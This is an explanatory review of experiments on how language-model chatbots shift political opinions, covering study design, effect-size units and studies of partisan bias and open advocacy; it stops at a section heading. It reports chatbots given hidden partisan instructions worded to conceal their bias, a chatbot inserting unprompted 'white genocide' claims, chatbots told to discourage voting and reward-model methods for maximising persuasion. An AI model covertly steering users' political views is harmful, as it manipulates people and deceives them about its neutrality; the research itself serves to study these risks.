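# Language model persuasion through partisan bias and misinformation: what the experiments found

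## How experiments measure whether a language model changes beliefs

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, learn history and think through political questions. The models, and the companies that run them, could therefore influence people's opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describe how Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025.

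A language model could change opinions by taking a side, by stating falsehoods, or by framing, which means choosing which aspects of a subject to stress and in what words and order. Social scientists have mostly studied this influence by experiment. Experiments on all three share a basic design and a few units of measurement, and their results are easy to misread without knowing both.

### One experiment from start to finish

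Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used the usual design in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, but with an unusually large sample of 76,977 adults in the UK. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays its members to take part in studies. Each participant passed a short writing test, gave consent and received one political issue at random. They then rated three statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in a text box.

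The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to chat with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, all participants rated the same statements again and read a debriefing. The researchers calculated the effect by subtracting the control group's average final rating from the treated group's. If the treated group averaged 62 and the control group 53, the effect would be 9 points.

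Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference between the groups to the conversation. If people chose whether to chat with a persuasive model, those who did might already be more curious about the issue or more trusting of AI, and their opinions might have shifted anyway. Under random assignment, the groups differ only by chance and by the conversation, and with thousands of participants chance contributes little.

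The first rating helps but isn't essential. Hackenburg and colleagues used it to adjust for people's starting opinions, which makes the estimate more precise because much of the variation in final opinions comes from differences in where people started. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, measured opinions only after people had read a text, and relied on randomisation to make the groups alike on average. This design loses some precision but avoids alerting people in advance to the opinions under study.

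An experiment's results describe the kind of people it recruited. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports experiments on people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, included only people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory they chose themselves. Neither sample is a cross-section of the public, and including only unsure people greatly affects the calculations below.

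Dropout is also a threat, since it can undo the randomisation if more people quit one version of the chat than another. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants left after assignment, with some sign that the losses differed between conditions. The main results held when the researchers replaced each missing answer with the person's first rating, which assumes no change. They also followed up with some participants a month later and found that between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of a chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

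### What the choice of control decides

The measured effect of a text depends on what it is compared with. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write propaganda articles. Of people who had read no article on the topic, 24.4 percent agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 43.5 percent of those who read the GPT-3 version, a gain of 19.1 percentage points. But 47.4 percent agreed after reading the original propaganda by human authors, 3.9 points more than after reading the GPT-3 version. The comparison with no article measures the whole effect of reading one, while the comparison with human-written propaganda measures only the difference made by having a machine write it.

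A human-written control text may also be slanted. Shu and colleagues compared people who read GPT-4o summaries with people who read Wikipedia summaries. A difference between the two groups shows that the texts affected readers differently, but it doesn't by itself show which text is slanted.

Another possible control is an ordinary chatbot. Velez and colleagues gave people a custom-built assistant for eight weeks. For one group, it had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group had the same assistant without those instructions. Comparing the groups removes the effect of ordinary chatbot use on opinion. It would also remove the effect of any political lean in the unmodified model, because both groups would have been exposed to it. This control is therefore suitable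 for testing hidden instructions but useless for detecting a default slant.

To isolate the effect of the argument, researchers often have the control group chat about a different topic. Both groups spend time with a chatbot and answer the same questions, but only the treatment group hears the argument. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used fluoride, recycling, antibiotics and artificial sweeteners as the control topics.

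In some experiments, the control group also talks with the persuading model. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), participants in every group talked with a model that tried to change their minds. Some groups first read a warning about bias, while the control group saw a blank screen. The difference between the groups measures the effect of the warning, but not how persuasive the model was without it.

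Costello and colleagues assigned people to a model that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory, and compared each person's belief before and after. They included no control group because earlier studies with this design had found almost no change among people who chatted about an unrelated topic. This is sensible, but the estimated effect in each direction then depends on the assumption that belief would have been just as stable in the new sample. If answering twice were enough to raise belief by two points, the experiment would overstate the effect of arguing for the theory and understate the effect of arguing against it, though the difference between the two groups would stay the same.

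### Judging, favouring and acting

"Belief" is a loose term for what these ratings measure. A truth judgement is a person's view of whether a claim is true, which Costello and colleagues measured with a slider from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). An attitude is support for or opposition to something, such as a universal basic income of $1,500 a month, and no fact-check can settle it. Behaviour is what a person does, such as signing a petition with a real name and email address.

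People can change on one of these without changing on the others. Someone may learn that a policy costs less than they thought and still oppose it, or support a cause for years and never sign a petition for it.

The petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on how much effects on attitudes differ from effects on behaviour. Models urged people to sign real petitions, and the study counted only those who completed every step as having signed. The chats raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the chat that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Of those eight strategies, supplying facts about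 the issue changed attitudes most and raised signing least, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

Those correlations are limited evidence because, with eight or fifteen data points, only a strong relationship would stand out. A modest link remains possible. An exploratory analysis in the same study is more suggestive. It found that attitudes moved mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. Winning people over and getting supporters to act therefore look like two different processes.

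Many experiments ask people what they intend to do, such as how likely they would be to share a post, instead of measuring their behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools results across experiments, lists attitude change, policy support, behavioural intention, compliance and "perceived message effectiveness" among the outcomes in its source studies. Perceived effectiveness measures how people rate the message, and a reader can rate a message as effective without being persuaded by it.

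### The units

The simplest unit is a point on the scale participants used. Because scales differ in length, one point is a hundredth of the range on a 0–100 scale and a quarter of the range on a 1–5 scale.

An effect in percentage points is normally a change in the share of people who agree. If 24 percent agree without an article and 43 percent agree with one, the difference is 19 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues use the same term in their 2025 experiments for points on the 0–100 scale. An effect of 9 there means that the average rating rose by 9, not that nine people in a hundred changed sides. The average would rise by 9 if everyone moved by 9, or if one person in ten moved by 90 and the rest didn't move.

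A standard deviation describes how widely answers spread around their average. Dividing an effect by it gives a standardised effect, and the best-known version is Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average in treated group − average in control group) ÷ standard deviation

Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, describes the variants of *d*. Hedges' *g* corrects a slight upward bias in *d* by multiplying it by 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9), where *N* is the number of participants. With a thousand participants the correction is under a tenth of one percent, so *d* and *g* are interchangeable in most of these experiments. A third version, *d<sub>z</sub>*, is not interchangeable with them because it divides the average change by the spread of the changes. When people's second answers closely track their first, the changes vary much less than the answers, so the same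 shift gives a larger *d<sub>z</sub>* than *d*.

Researchers often call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following the statistician Jacob Cohen. Lakens considers these labels arbitrary and points out that an intervention that reliably reduced suicide with a *d* of 0.1 would matter enormously.

Velez and colleagues report one effect in three units. At the end of their study, some participants had a single, openly persuasive chat about basic income, which moved their views by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers also treated one question as a hypothetical ballot, counting neutral answers as votes against, and found that the chat shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. This last figure, which sounds the most dramatic, depends on how many people were close to the line between yes and no.

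A 95 percent confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that comes from sampling only some people. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. For the open chat, the interval ran from 0.305 to 0.412 standard deviations, well above zero. For the eight weeks of hidden persuasion, the estimate was 0.034, with an interval from roughly zero to 0.069, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to one about twice the estimate.

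The figure of 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, including on people whom the treatment never reached. In this case, 40 percent of the group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. Assignment raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07 (the researchers report 0.068), which estimates the effect on people who got the argument because of their assignment. This estimate assumes that assignment had no effect on anyone who did not get the argument. A company that wants to know what a hidden instruction would achieve across its users needs the first number, while the second is closer to the effect of the message on people who receive it.

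### Why a large *g* may not mean a large change

When the model in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues argued that a conspiracy theory was true, belief rose by 13.6 points on the 0–100 scale. The researchers also give this as *g* = 1.19, well past Cohen's threshold for "large". Dividing one by the other recovers the spread of first ratings that they used:

13.6 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 11.4 points

That is narrow for a scale of 100 points, and the cause is recruitment. Only people who rated the theory strictly between 25 and 75 got in. Even if half of them had sat at one limit and half at the other, the standard deviation could not have exceeded 25. Take 25 as an illustrative spread for a less selected sample, and the same shift becomes 13.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 0.54. The average change in belief is identical in both sums. (An unselected sample might of course have moved by some other amount, since it would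 include firm believers and firm sceptics, so 0.54 is not a forecast.)

Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size*, calls this problem range restriction: cutting off the tails of a sample shrinks its standard deviation and distorts any effect size standardised by it. In a reaction-time experiment he describes, older adults showed a larger effect than younger adults in milliseconds (86 against 53) but a smaller standardised effect (0.58 against 0.83), because the older group's times varied more. He also notes that readers tend to take a standardised effect as a fact about the population, although its divisor comes from the sample. For most purposes, he prefers original units with confidence intervals.

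In the history study by Shu and colleagues, readers of GPT-4o's default summaries gave answers 0.10 points more liberal on a five-point scale than readers of Wikipedia. The *d* was 0.14, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. On the five-point basic-income scale the standard deviation was about 1.4, so the same shift there would have given a *d* of only 0.07.

| Result | Shift in original units | Standardised effect | Implied spread |
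|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, arguing for a conspiracy theory | 13.6 on a 0–100 scale | 1.19 | 11.4 |
| The same shift with an illustrative spread | 13.6 on a 0–100 scale | 0.54 | 25 |
| Shu and colleagues, default AI summary against Wikipedia | 0.10 on a five-point scale | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Velez and colleagues, one open chat | 0.49 on a five-point scale | 0.36 | 1.4 |

The conspiracy result is more than eight times the history result as a standardised effect, and about five times as large as a share of each scale's length (13.6 percent compared with 2.5 percent). Neither ratio shows which kind of text is more persuasive, because the conspiracy study measured truth judgements in people chosen for their uncertainty, while the history study measured political attitudes in a sample built to resemble the US population. Velez and colleagues compare their effect of 0.034 for hidden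 persuasion with two others: 0.36 for the open chat, and an average of 0.45 from nine trials on conspiracy beliefs. The first comparison is more reliable because both effects come from the same pool of participants and the same questions.

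## Partisan bias: a chatbot given a party's leaning

Partisan bias is a lean in a model's answers towards the positions of one political party or ideology, whatever its cause. Models can lean without being told to. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments on controversial questions, while Gemini offered both left- and right-leaning ones. Shu and colleagues use the term "prompting bias" for the slant someone creates by instructing a model to take a perspective or to persuade. A chatbot that answers like a Republican because its instructions tell it to has both partisan bias and prompting bias.

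A chatbot given a party's leaning can show that leaning or hide it. An open advocate argues for a candidate, policy or claim, so its user knows from the start which side it is on. A biased assistant answers questions and gives advice like any other chatbot, so its user has to infer the bias from its answers. People might resist an assistant less because they think they are only looking something up.

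Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested biased assistants on American partisans. (The paper first appeared in 2024 as *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*.)

### A hidden instruction before every message

The researchers recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats through Prolific and told them only that they would use AI language models to complete some tasks. They randomly assigned 95 people to a liberal chatbot, 93 to a conservative one and 111 to a neutral one. Each person kept the same chatbot for two tasks, one about policy opinions and one about a city budget. In both, people gave an answer, exchanged messages with the chatbot, and answered again. They could exchange between 3 and 20 messages, but the average was five and nobody reached 20.

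All three versions ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, with a hidden instruction in front of every message the participant sent. In the conservative version, this instruction began "Respond as a radical right US Republican". It then stated a position on the topic, banned words such as "Republican" and "conservative", and told the model to be brief and avoid the first person. The liberal version had a mirror-image instruction. The researchers tried several wordings and preferred "radical" to "far" partly because it produced answers that hid the bias better.

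The instructions left little for the model to infer. In the budget task, participants divided money among four items. The conservative version of the chatbot was instructed to favor more money for public safety and veterans, and the liberal version to favor more for education and welfare. The experiment therefore tests a chatbot with assigned positions and concealed partisanship. A party label alone might have produced weaker or less consistent answers.

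Fisher and colleagues checked that the instructions worked by giving each version the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. The two partisan versions scored on the expected sides, and the neutral version refused to take a stance on 76 percent of the items. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that models tend to mirror cues about the person asking, so a score on such a test may partly reflect who the model infers is asking. This matters more for claims about a model's default politics than for checking whether instructions as blunt as these worked.

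The researchers also told the neutral version to respond as a neutral US citizen, though a University of Washington summary, *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views*, calls it "a base model". Their comparisons measure how far the partisan versions moved people relative to a chatbot told to be neutral, rather than an ordinary one.

### Opinions on obscure policies

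The opinion task used policies that divide American liberals and conservatives but that few people know much about. Two have mostly conservative support. Covenant marriage is a marriage licence, available in three states, that requires counselling beforehand and restricts the grounds for divorce. Unilateralism means acting in foreign affairs without regard to other countries' support. The other two, with mostly liberal support, are the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trafficking in wildlife and plants, and multifamily zoning, which sets aside areas for buildings with several homes. Each participant discussed one topic from each pair.

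People mostly used the chatbot as a search engine, with about 81 percent opening by asking what the topic was and only about 6 percent asking for the model's opinion. One published conversation shows how a slant can reach someone who is just asking for information. A Republican who initially agreed with multifamily zoning asked the conservative version what it meant, then said it sounded like a good way to house people who couldn't afford to buy. The model agreed but listed opponents' concerns about overcrowding, traffic and property values. When the participant suggested that expensive buildings might avoid the problem, the model gave more of the opponents' arguments. By the end the participant strongly disagreed with the policy, although the model never said, as its own view, that anyone should oppose it.

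Participants rated their agreement on a six-point scale. Before the chat, they could also answer that they didn't know enough to say, which the researchers scored as the midpoint. Afterwards, they had to pick a side. Much of the measured change therefore comes from people forming a first opinion, but this is equally true of those who talked to the neutral version.

The researchers analysed the changes with ordinal logistic regression, a method for outcomes that come in ordered steps. They ran it separately for each party and coded conservative shifts as positive. For Democrats who discussed a conservative-supported topic with the conservative model, the coefficient was 0.98. Coefficients of this kind are logarithms of odds ratios, so it converts to:

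*e*<sup>0.98</sup> ≈ 2.7

This result means that a Democrat's odds of shifting at least a given distance in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high with the conservative model as with the neutral one. The method assumes that this ratio is the same for every distance. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by 2.7 multiplies the probability by less than 2.7. If 20 percent of Democrats had shifted two steps or more with the neutral model, the odds would be 0.25. The odds with the conservative model would then be about 0.67, which is a probability of about 40 percent.

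| Topic | Participants | Model | Coefficient | Odds ratio for a more conservative shift | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative-supported | Democrats | Liberal | −0.85 | 0.43 | .02 |
| Conservative-supported | Democrats | Conservative | 0.98 | 2.7 | .007 |
| Conservative-supported | Republicans | Liberal | −0.79 | 0.45 | .03 |
| Conservative-supported | Republicans | Conservative | 0.19 | 1.2 | .58 |
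| Liberal-supported | Democrats | Liberal | 0.01 | 1.0 | .98 |
| Liberal-supported | Democrats | Conservative | 1.44 | 4.2 | <.001 |
| Liberal-supported | Republicans | Liberal | 0.20 | 1.2 | .56 |
| Liberal-supported | Republicans | Conservative | 1.42 | 4.1 | <.001 |

The *p*-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if the partisan model had no effect beyond the neutral one's. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when *p* is below .05. Five of the eight comparisons meet this threshold, all in the direction of the model's bias, and three of those five involve people talking to a model biased toward the other side. The sizes of the effects are much less certain than their directions. For example, the coefficient and test statistic for the estimate of 2.7 imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.3 to 5.4.

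In one of the three null results, Republicans who discussed a conservative-supported topic with the conservative model did not move detectably further than those who used the neutral model. Fisher and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which these participants already agreed strongly and had little room to move. But the topics were chosen to be obscure, and 53 percent of Republicans reported no prior knowledge of the conservative-supported ones. Republicans without prior knowledge can hardly have begun with strong agreement, yet the conservative model had no detectable effect on them either. A ceiling could instead have arisen during the chat, if a neutral description was enough to persuade Republicans. The experiment may also have missed a real effect, since the interval for this null result runs from an odds ratio of about 0.6 to 2.4, nearly as high as the estimate for Democrats.

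On the liberal-supported topics, the liberal model moved neither party further than the neutral model did. The researchers attribute this to the neutral model, which, to their surprise, moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position and so left the liberal model little to add. They suggest that party leaders have given people no cue about which side to take on little-known issues, so a conservative might become more supportive of the Lacey Act on learning that it carries criminal penalties. It is also possible that the neutral model's descriptions leaned liberal, or that a fair description of a law against wildlife trafficking appeals to most people. A group that read a short factual text without any chatbot could have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but the experiment had none.

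The conservative model looks far more powerful than the liberal one on these topics, with odds ratios above 4, the largest in the table, but both were compared with a neutral model that was itself moving people left. The gap between the conservative and liberal models doesn't depend on the neutral model and is well established, but it's unclear how much of the gap each model contributed.

The researchers repeated the analysis on people with no prior knowledge of the topic and say the results did not change. That is roughly right for the conservative-supported topics, though the *p*-value for the liberal model's effect on Republicans rose to .09 in the smaller sample. For the liberal-supported topics, the appendix gives identical figures for Democrats and Republicans, and they exactly match the full-sample Republican figures. This looks like a copying error, so those figures can't support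 the claim.

### Dividing a city budget

In the second task, participants played the mayor of their city and divided leftover money among public safety, school education, welfare and veteran services. They entered four percentages adding up to 100, received the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and submitted a final split. The chatbot had instructions not to suggest exact figures.

Participants treated the model as an adviser. About 48 percent asked for its opinion, and only 20 percent asked for facts. The model's lean was also easier to see in this task because it recommended priorities outright, which is closer to open advocacy. One Republican initially gave 30 percent each to education, public safety and veterans, and 10 percent to welfare. This participant told the liberal version that veterans mattered more than welfare and that welfare discouraged people from working, but still doubled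 welfare to 20 percent and raised education to 40 percent, taking all the money from public safety and leaving veterans at 30 percent.

In each party, people who talked to the model with the other party's leaning changed the most on average. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education funding by 5.7 percentage points (95 percent interval, 2.4 to 9.0).

| Service | Democrats with conservative model: change in points (95% interval) | *p* against neutral model | Republicans with liberal model: change in points (95% interval) | *p* against neutral model |
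|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | <.01 | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) | .03 |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | .08 | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) | .06 |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | .13 | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) | <.01 |
| Veteran services | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | <.01 | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) | .60 |

These figures are before-and-after changes within one group and don't subtract the neutral group's change. The *p*-values come from a comparison with the neutral group, so a change can differ from zero without differing significantly from the neutral group's. Democrats who used the conservative model raised public safety by 3.0 points, with an interval that excludes zero, but the comparison with the neutral model gave *p* = .13. Some of that rise might also have happened after a chat with the neutral model. The 5.7-point cut to education passes both tests, but it does not estimate the conservative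 model's effect relative to the neutral one.

Across both parties and both partisan models, 12 of the 16 comparisons with the neutral model were significant at the .05 level. The four that weren't are in the table above, and all involved people talking to the other side's model. In their discussion, Fisher and colleagues write that people shifted even more when the model shared their politics. That is hard to reconcile with their report that opposing models produced the largest average changes, and with the opinion task, where two of the three null results came from people whose model shared their party's leaning. The safer reading is that both kinds of pairing changed people's budgets, and that the experiment can't show which had the larger effect.

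The 16 tests also overlap because the shares must add up to 100. Money added to veterans must come from other services, so one change of mind can produce several significant results. The consistent pattern across services is still good evidence that the instructions changed people's allocations.

### Same techniques, different frames?

Fisher and colleagues then examined what the models had done differently in the budget conversations. They had GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, label the persuasion techniques in each conversation from a list of 23, including appeals to values, appeals to authority and repetition. Researchers checked 5 percent of the conversations, or about 15, and judged 96 percent of the labels reasonable. They did not check for techniques that GPT-4 had missed.

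A chi-square test of the persuasion techniques used by the three versions gave 24.5, with *p* = .07. The test measures how far the counts differ from what one would expect if all three versions used the same underlying mix of techniques. The researchers concluded that the versions did not differ significantly, and wrote in the passage's heading that biased models use different frames "instead of" different persuasion techniques.

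The test can't support "instead of". A *p*-value of .07 means that if the versions used the same mix, a difference at least this large would turn up about 7 times in 100. That is weak evidence of a difference, just short of the usual cut-off, and not evidence that the mixes were the same. To show that they were, the researchers would have had to decide how large a difference they could ignore and then show that the data ruled out anything larger. A second list of techniques also produced no significant difference, but it covered the same conversations, so it adds less than new data would.

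The result for frames was much clearer. GPT-4 labelled which aspects of the budget each conversation stressed, using categories from research on news coverage. Framing differed across the versions of the chatbot (chi-square = 86.34, *p* ≤ .001), and both partisan versions differed from the neutral one (16.92 for the liberal version and 52.07 for the conservative). The liberal version differed most on fairness and equality and on economics, and the conservative version on policy evaluation, security and defence, and health and safety.

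The framing follows partly from the instructions. A model told to favour police and veterans will emphasise security, and one told to favour schools and welfare will emphasise fairness. The frames came with a recommendation, so the analysis can't show whether emphasis alone would have persuaded anyone. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) instead kept the facts the same and varied only the moral values the chatbot stressed.

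The facts may also have differed between versions. Fisher and colleagues report no fact-check of the answers in the paper or its appendix, and their debriefing told participants that the information was potentially false. They asked participants how many of the model's comments seemed incorrect, but people who had never heard of the Lacey Act could not judge that. Many sentences in the budget task were value judgements rather than factual claims. In the opinion task, where most people opened by asking for a definition, a partisan model could have shifted opinions just by describing a policy wrongly.

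### Noticing the bias

At the end, participants said whether they thought the models had been biased. In the two partisan groups, 54 percent answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". Counts in the appendix imply that 15 percent of those with the neutral version (17 of 111) gave the same answers. The hidden instructions made people much more likely to suspect bias, but nearly half of those who used a partisan model did not report it.

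Fisher and colleagues found no significant effect of noticing the bias in either task and concluded that people who noticed it were moved about as much as those who did not. They also reported that people who rated their own AI knowledge above average shifted less. They warn that neither comparison was randomized. People who know more about AI differ in other ways (among the Democrats, they were about six years younger on average), and whether someone notices a bias may depend on how the conversation went.

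Both analyses also lack the term needed to test whether noticing weakened the model's influence. The researchers added noticing to the regression as a separate term, which estimates whether noticers shifted more to the left or to the right overall. Testing for weaker influence requires an interaction term, which lets the model's effect differ between those who noticed and those who didn't. If noticing did protect people, noticers would move less to the left with the liberal model and less to the right with the conservative one. These differences would largely cancel out and leave the separate term near zero, which is what the researchers found.

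The AI-knowledge result has the same flaw. Its only clearly significant figure is a coefficient of −0.79 for Democrats on the conservative-supported topics. Negative values are liberal shifts, so Democrats who knew more about AI moved further left on those topics, whichever version of the model they talked to. Those who talked to the liberal model therefore moved further towards its bias. This was also the only one of 12 such tests with a p-value below .05, though two budget results had p-values of .08 and .09. The paper recommends AI education as a defence based on this finding, which is too weak to support it. DiGiuseppe and Robison provide better evidence on awareness, because they assigned warnings at random and found that the warnings made a model less persuasive.

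### How far the results reach

Splitting 299 people by party and by version leaves about 50 in each cell. The researchers chose this number to detect moderate effects on opinions, and it is enough to show that the partisan models moved people. But it is too few to tell whether Democrats are easier to move than Republicans, or to conclude from a null result that there was no effect. The sample also left out independents, who may be less attached to either side's positions.

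Participants gave their final answers right after the chat, so the experiment can't show whether any changes of mind lasted. In the budget task, some people may also have followed the advice because it was easy to do so. They were playing a mayor, they had just asked an adviser for help, and their decisions had no real consequences.

The effect of the model's age is harder to assess. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations behind current chatbots and wrote short answers under a single set of instructions. A newer model might argue better and hide its bias better, which would make these estimates too low. But it might also soften or refuse the hidden instruction to answer as a radical partisan, which would make the effect smaller.

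## Open advocacy: chatbots told to argue for a candidate or policy

Open advocacy, where a model plainly argues for a candidate, policy or claim, is the strongest form of partisan content that researchers have tested. The model's only task is to persuade, and it can use evidence, selective emphasis, rebuttals and, unless its instructions forbid them, false claims. By contrast, the biased assistants that Fisher and colleagues studied mostly answered questions. In the study by Velez and colleagues, one open chat moved views about ten times as far as eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

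### Rival chatbots in three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of two candidates: Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the US, Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, then chose the issue that mattered most to them (or, for half of the Americans, a personal quality such as integrity) and explained their views on it. The researchers put these answers in the model's instructions and also told it to be respectful and fact-based.

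According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the paper's supplement, the researchers told participants in the US experiment that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its real instructions only afterwards. Participants could still see which candidate the AI favoured once it started arguing.

None of the three election experiments had a neutral chatbot, so the main result is the gap in final preference between people who talked to the two rival chatbots, adjusted for their initial ratings. This gap adds together the movement towards each candidate, so it is about twice the average effect of a single chatbot. In Canada, for example, the standard pro-Carney chatbot moved people 4.6 points towards Carney, and the pro-Poilievre one moved them 5.2 points towards Poilievre.

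| Election | Participants, all versions | Gap between rival chatbots, standard version (95% interval) | Gap when the model had to avoid facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | not tested |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 4.2 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.2 |

The US gap is smaller partly because half of the US conversations were about personality, while all the Canadian and Polish ones were about policy. The regression implies a US gap of about 3.8 points for policy conversations and 1.9 for personality ones, so even the US policy gap is much smaller than the Canadian and Polish gaps. Americans may have known more about Harris and Trump than Canadians and Poles knew about their candidates, but the experiments also used different models and samples, so we can't tell from them what caused the remaining difference.

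A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, did have a control group, whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Among strong opponents of the measure, a chatbot arguing for it raised support by 14.8 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control. Among strong supporters, a chatbot arguing against it lowered support by 5.6 points. Among people with less extreme views, support was 22.7 points higher in those whose chatbot argued for the measure than in those whose chatbot argued against it. The groups were small (there were 99 strong opponents), so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the confidence intervals for all three exclude zero.

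In the US election experiment, the chatbots mainly changed the preferences of people who opposed their candidate. Supporters' preferences had less room to increase, but supporters became more likely to say they would vote. The pro-Trump chatbot raised this stated likelihood by 2.6 points among Trump supporters, and the pro-Harris one raised it by 2.4 among Harris supporters. The researchers also told each chatbot to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, for instance by arguing that one vote wouldn't change the outcome, but this had no detectable effect.

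More than a month later, 84 percent of the US participants answered again. Lin and colleagues used each person's change during the session to predict their change from the first rating to the follow-up. The coefficient for candidate preference was 0.34. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the paper, Vargiu and Nai (2025) therefore write that roughly a third of the effect persisted.

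The evidence for that one-third estimate is weaker than it sounds, because people's ratings can move during a session for reasons unrelated to which chatbot they talked to, and any such movement that lasts will raise the coefficient. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids this problem. The gap between them was 26 percent as large as the original and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Assignment still had a significant effect of about 3 percentage points on intentions to vote for Harris, but no significant effect on intentions to vote for Trump. The researchers note that the follow-up had little power to detect an effect this small. Better evidence of persistence comes from the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a GPT-4o chat remained after a month.

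### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Those UK experiments were mainly about why some chatbots persuade more than others. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues and varied the format, the model, its training and its instructions.

Conversations persuaded people more than single messages did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a chat with the same model moved it 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the chat added 3.6, an increase of 52 percent. The paper reports the increase for GPT-4o as 41 percent, but 2.94 is 48 percent of 6.1. A chat also takes longer than a short message and can contain more arguments, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the back-and-forth itself.

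Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model, the researchers' measure of size, added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model replies, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated size, released in August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers' curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. Among commercial models, whose makers all use different post-training, size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness.

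The researchers also tried training models specifically to persuade. Having models imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. Using a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be, worked better. The system generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for two open models, which anyone can download and modify, but only about 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8 for commercial models. With this method, a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so building a persuasive chatbot doesn't require access to the largest models.

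The instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Each model received one of eight persuasion strategies at random, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals did worse than the basic instruction.

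Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this result to information density, which they define as the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. The average correlation was 0.77, but with so few strategies its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The reward model's effects fit the same pattern, with both the number of claims and persuasion increasing most in the open models.

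The Canadian and Polish experiments tested the effect of facts by telling the chatbots not to use them, which cut the gap between rival chatbots by more than half. But the instruction also banned rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking and "reason-based persuasion strategies", and the resulting messages compared candidates to ships' captains and gardeners. The experiments show that reasoned argument with facts persuades better than vague metaphor, but not how much of the difference comes from the facts.

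### Tailoring adds little

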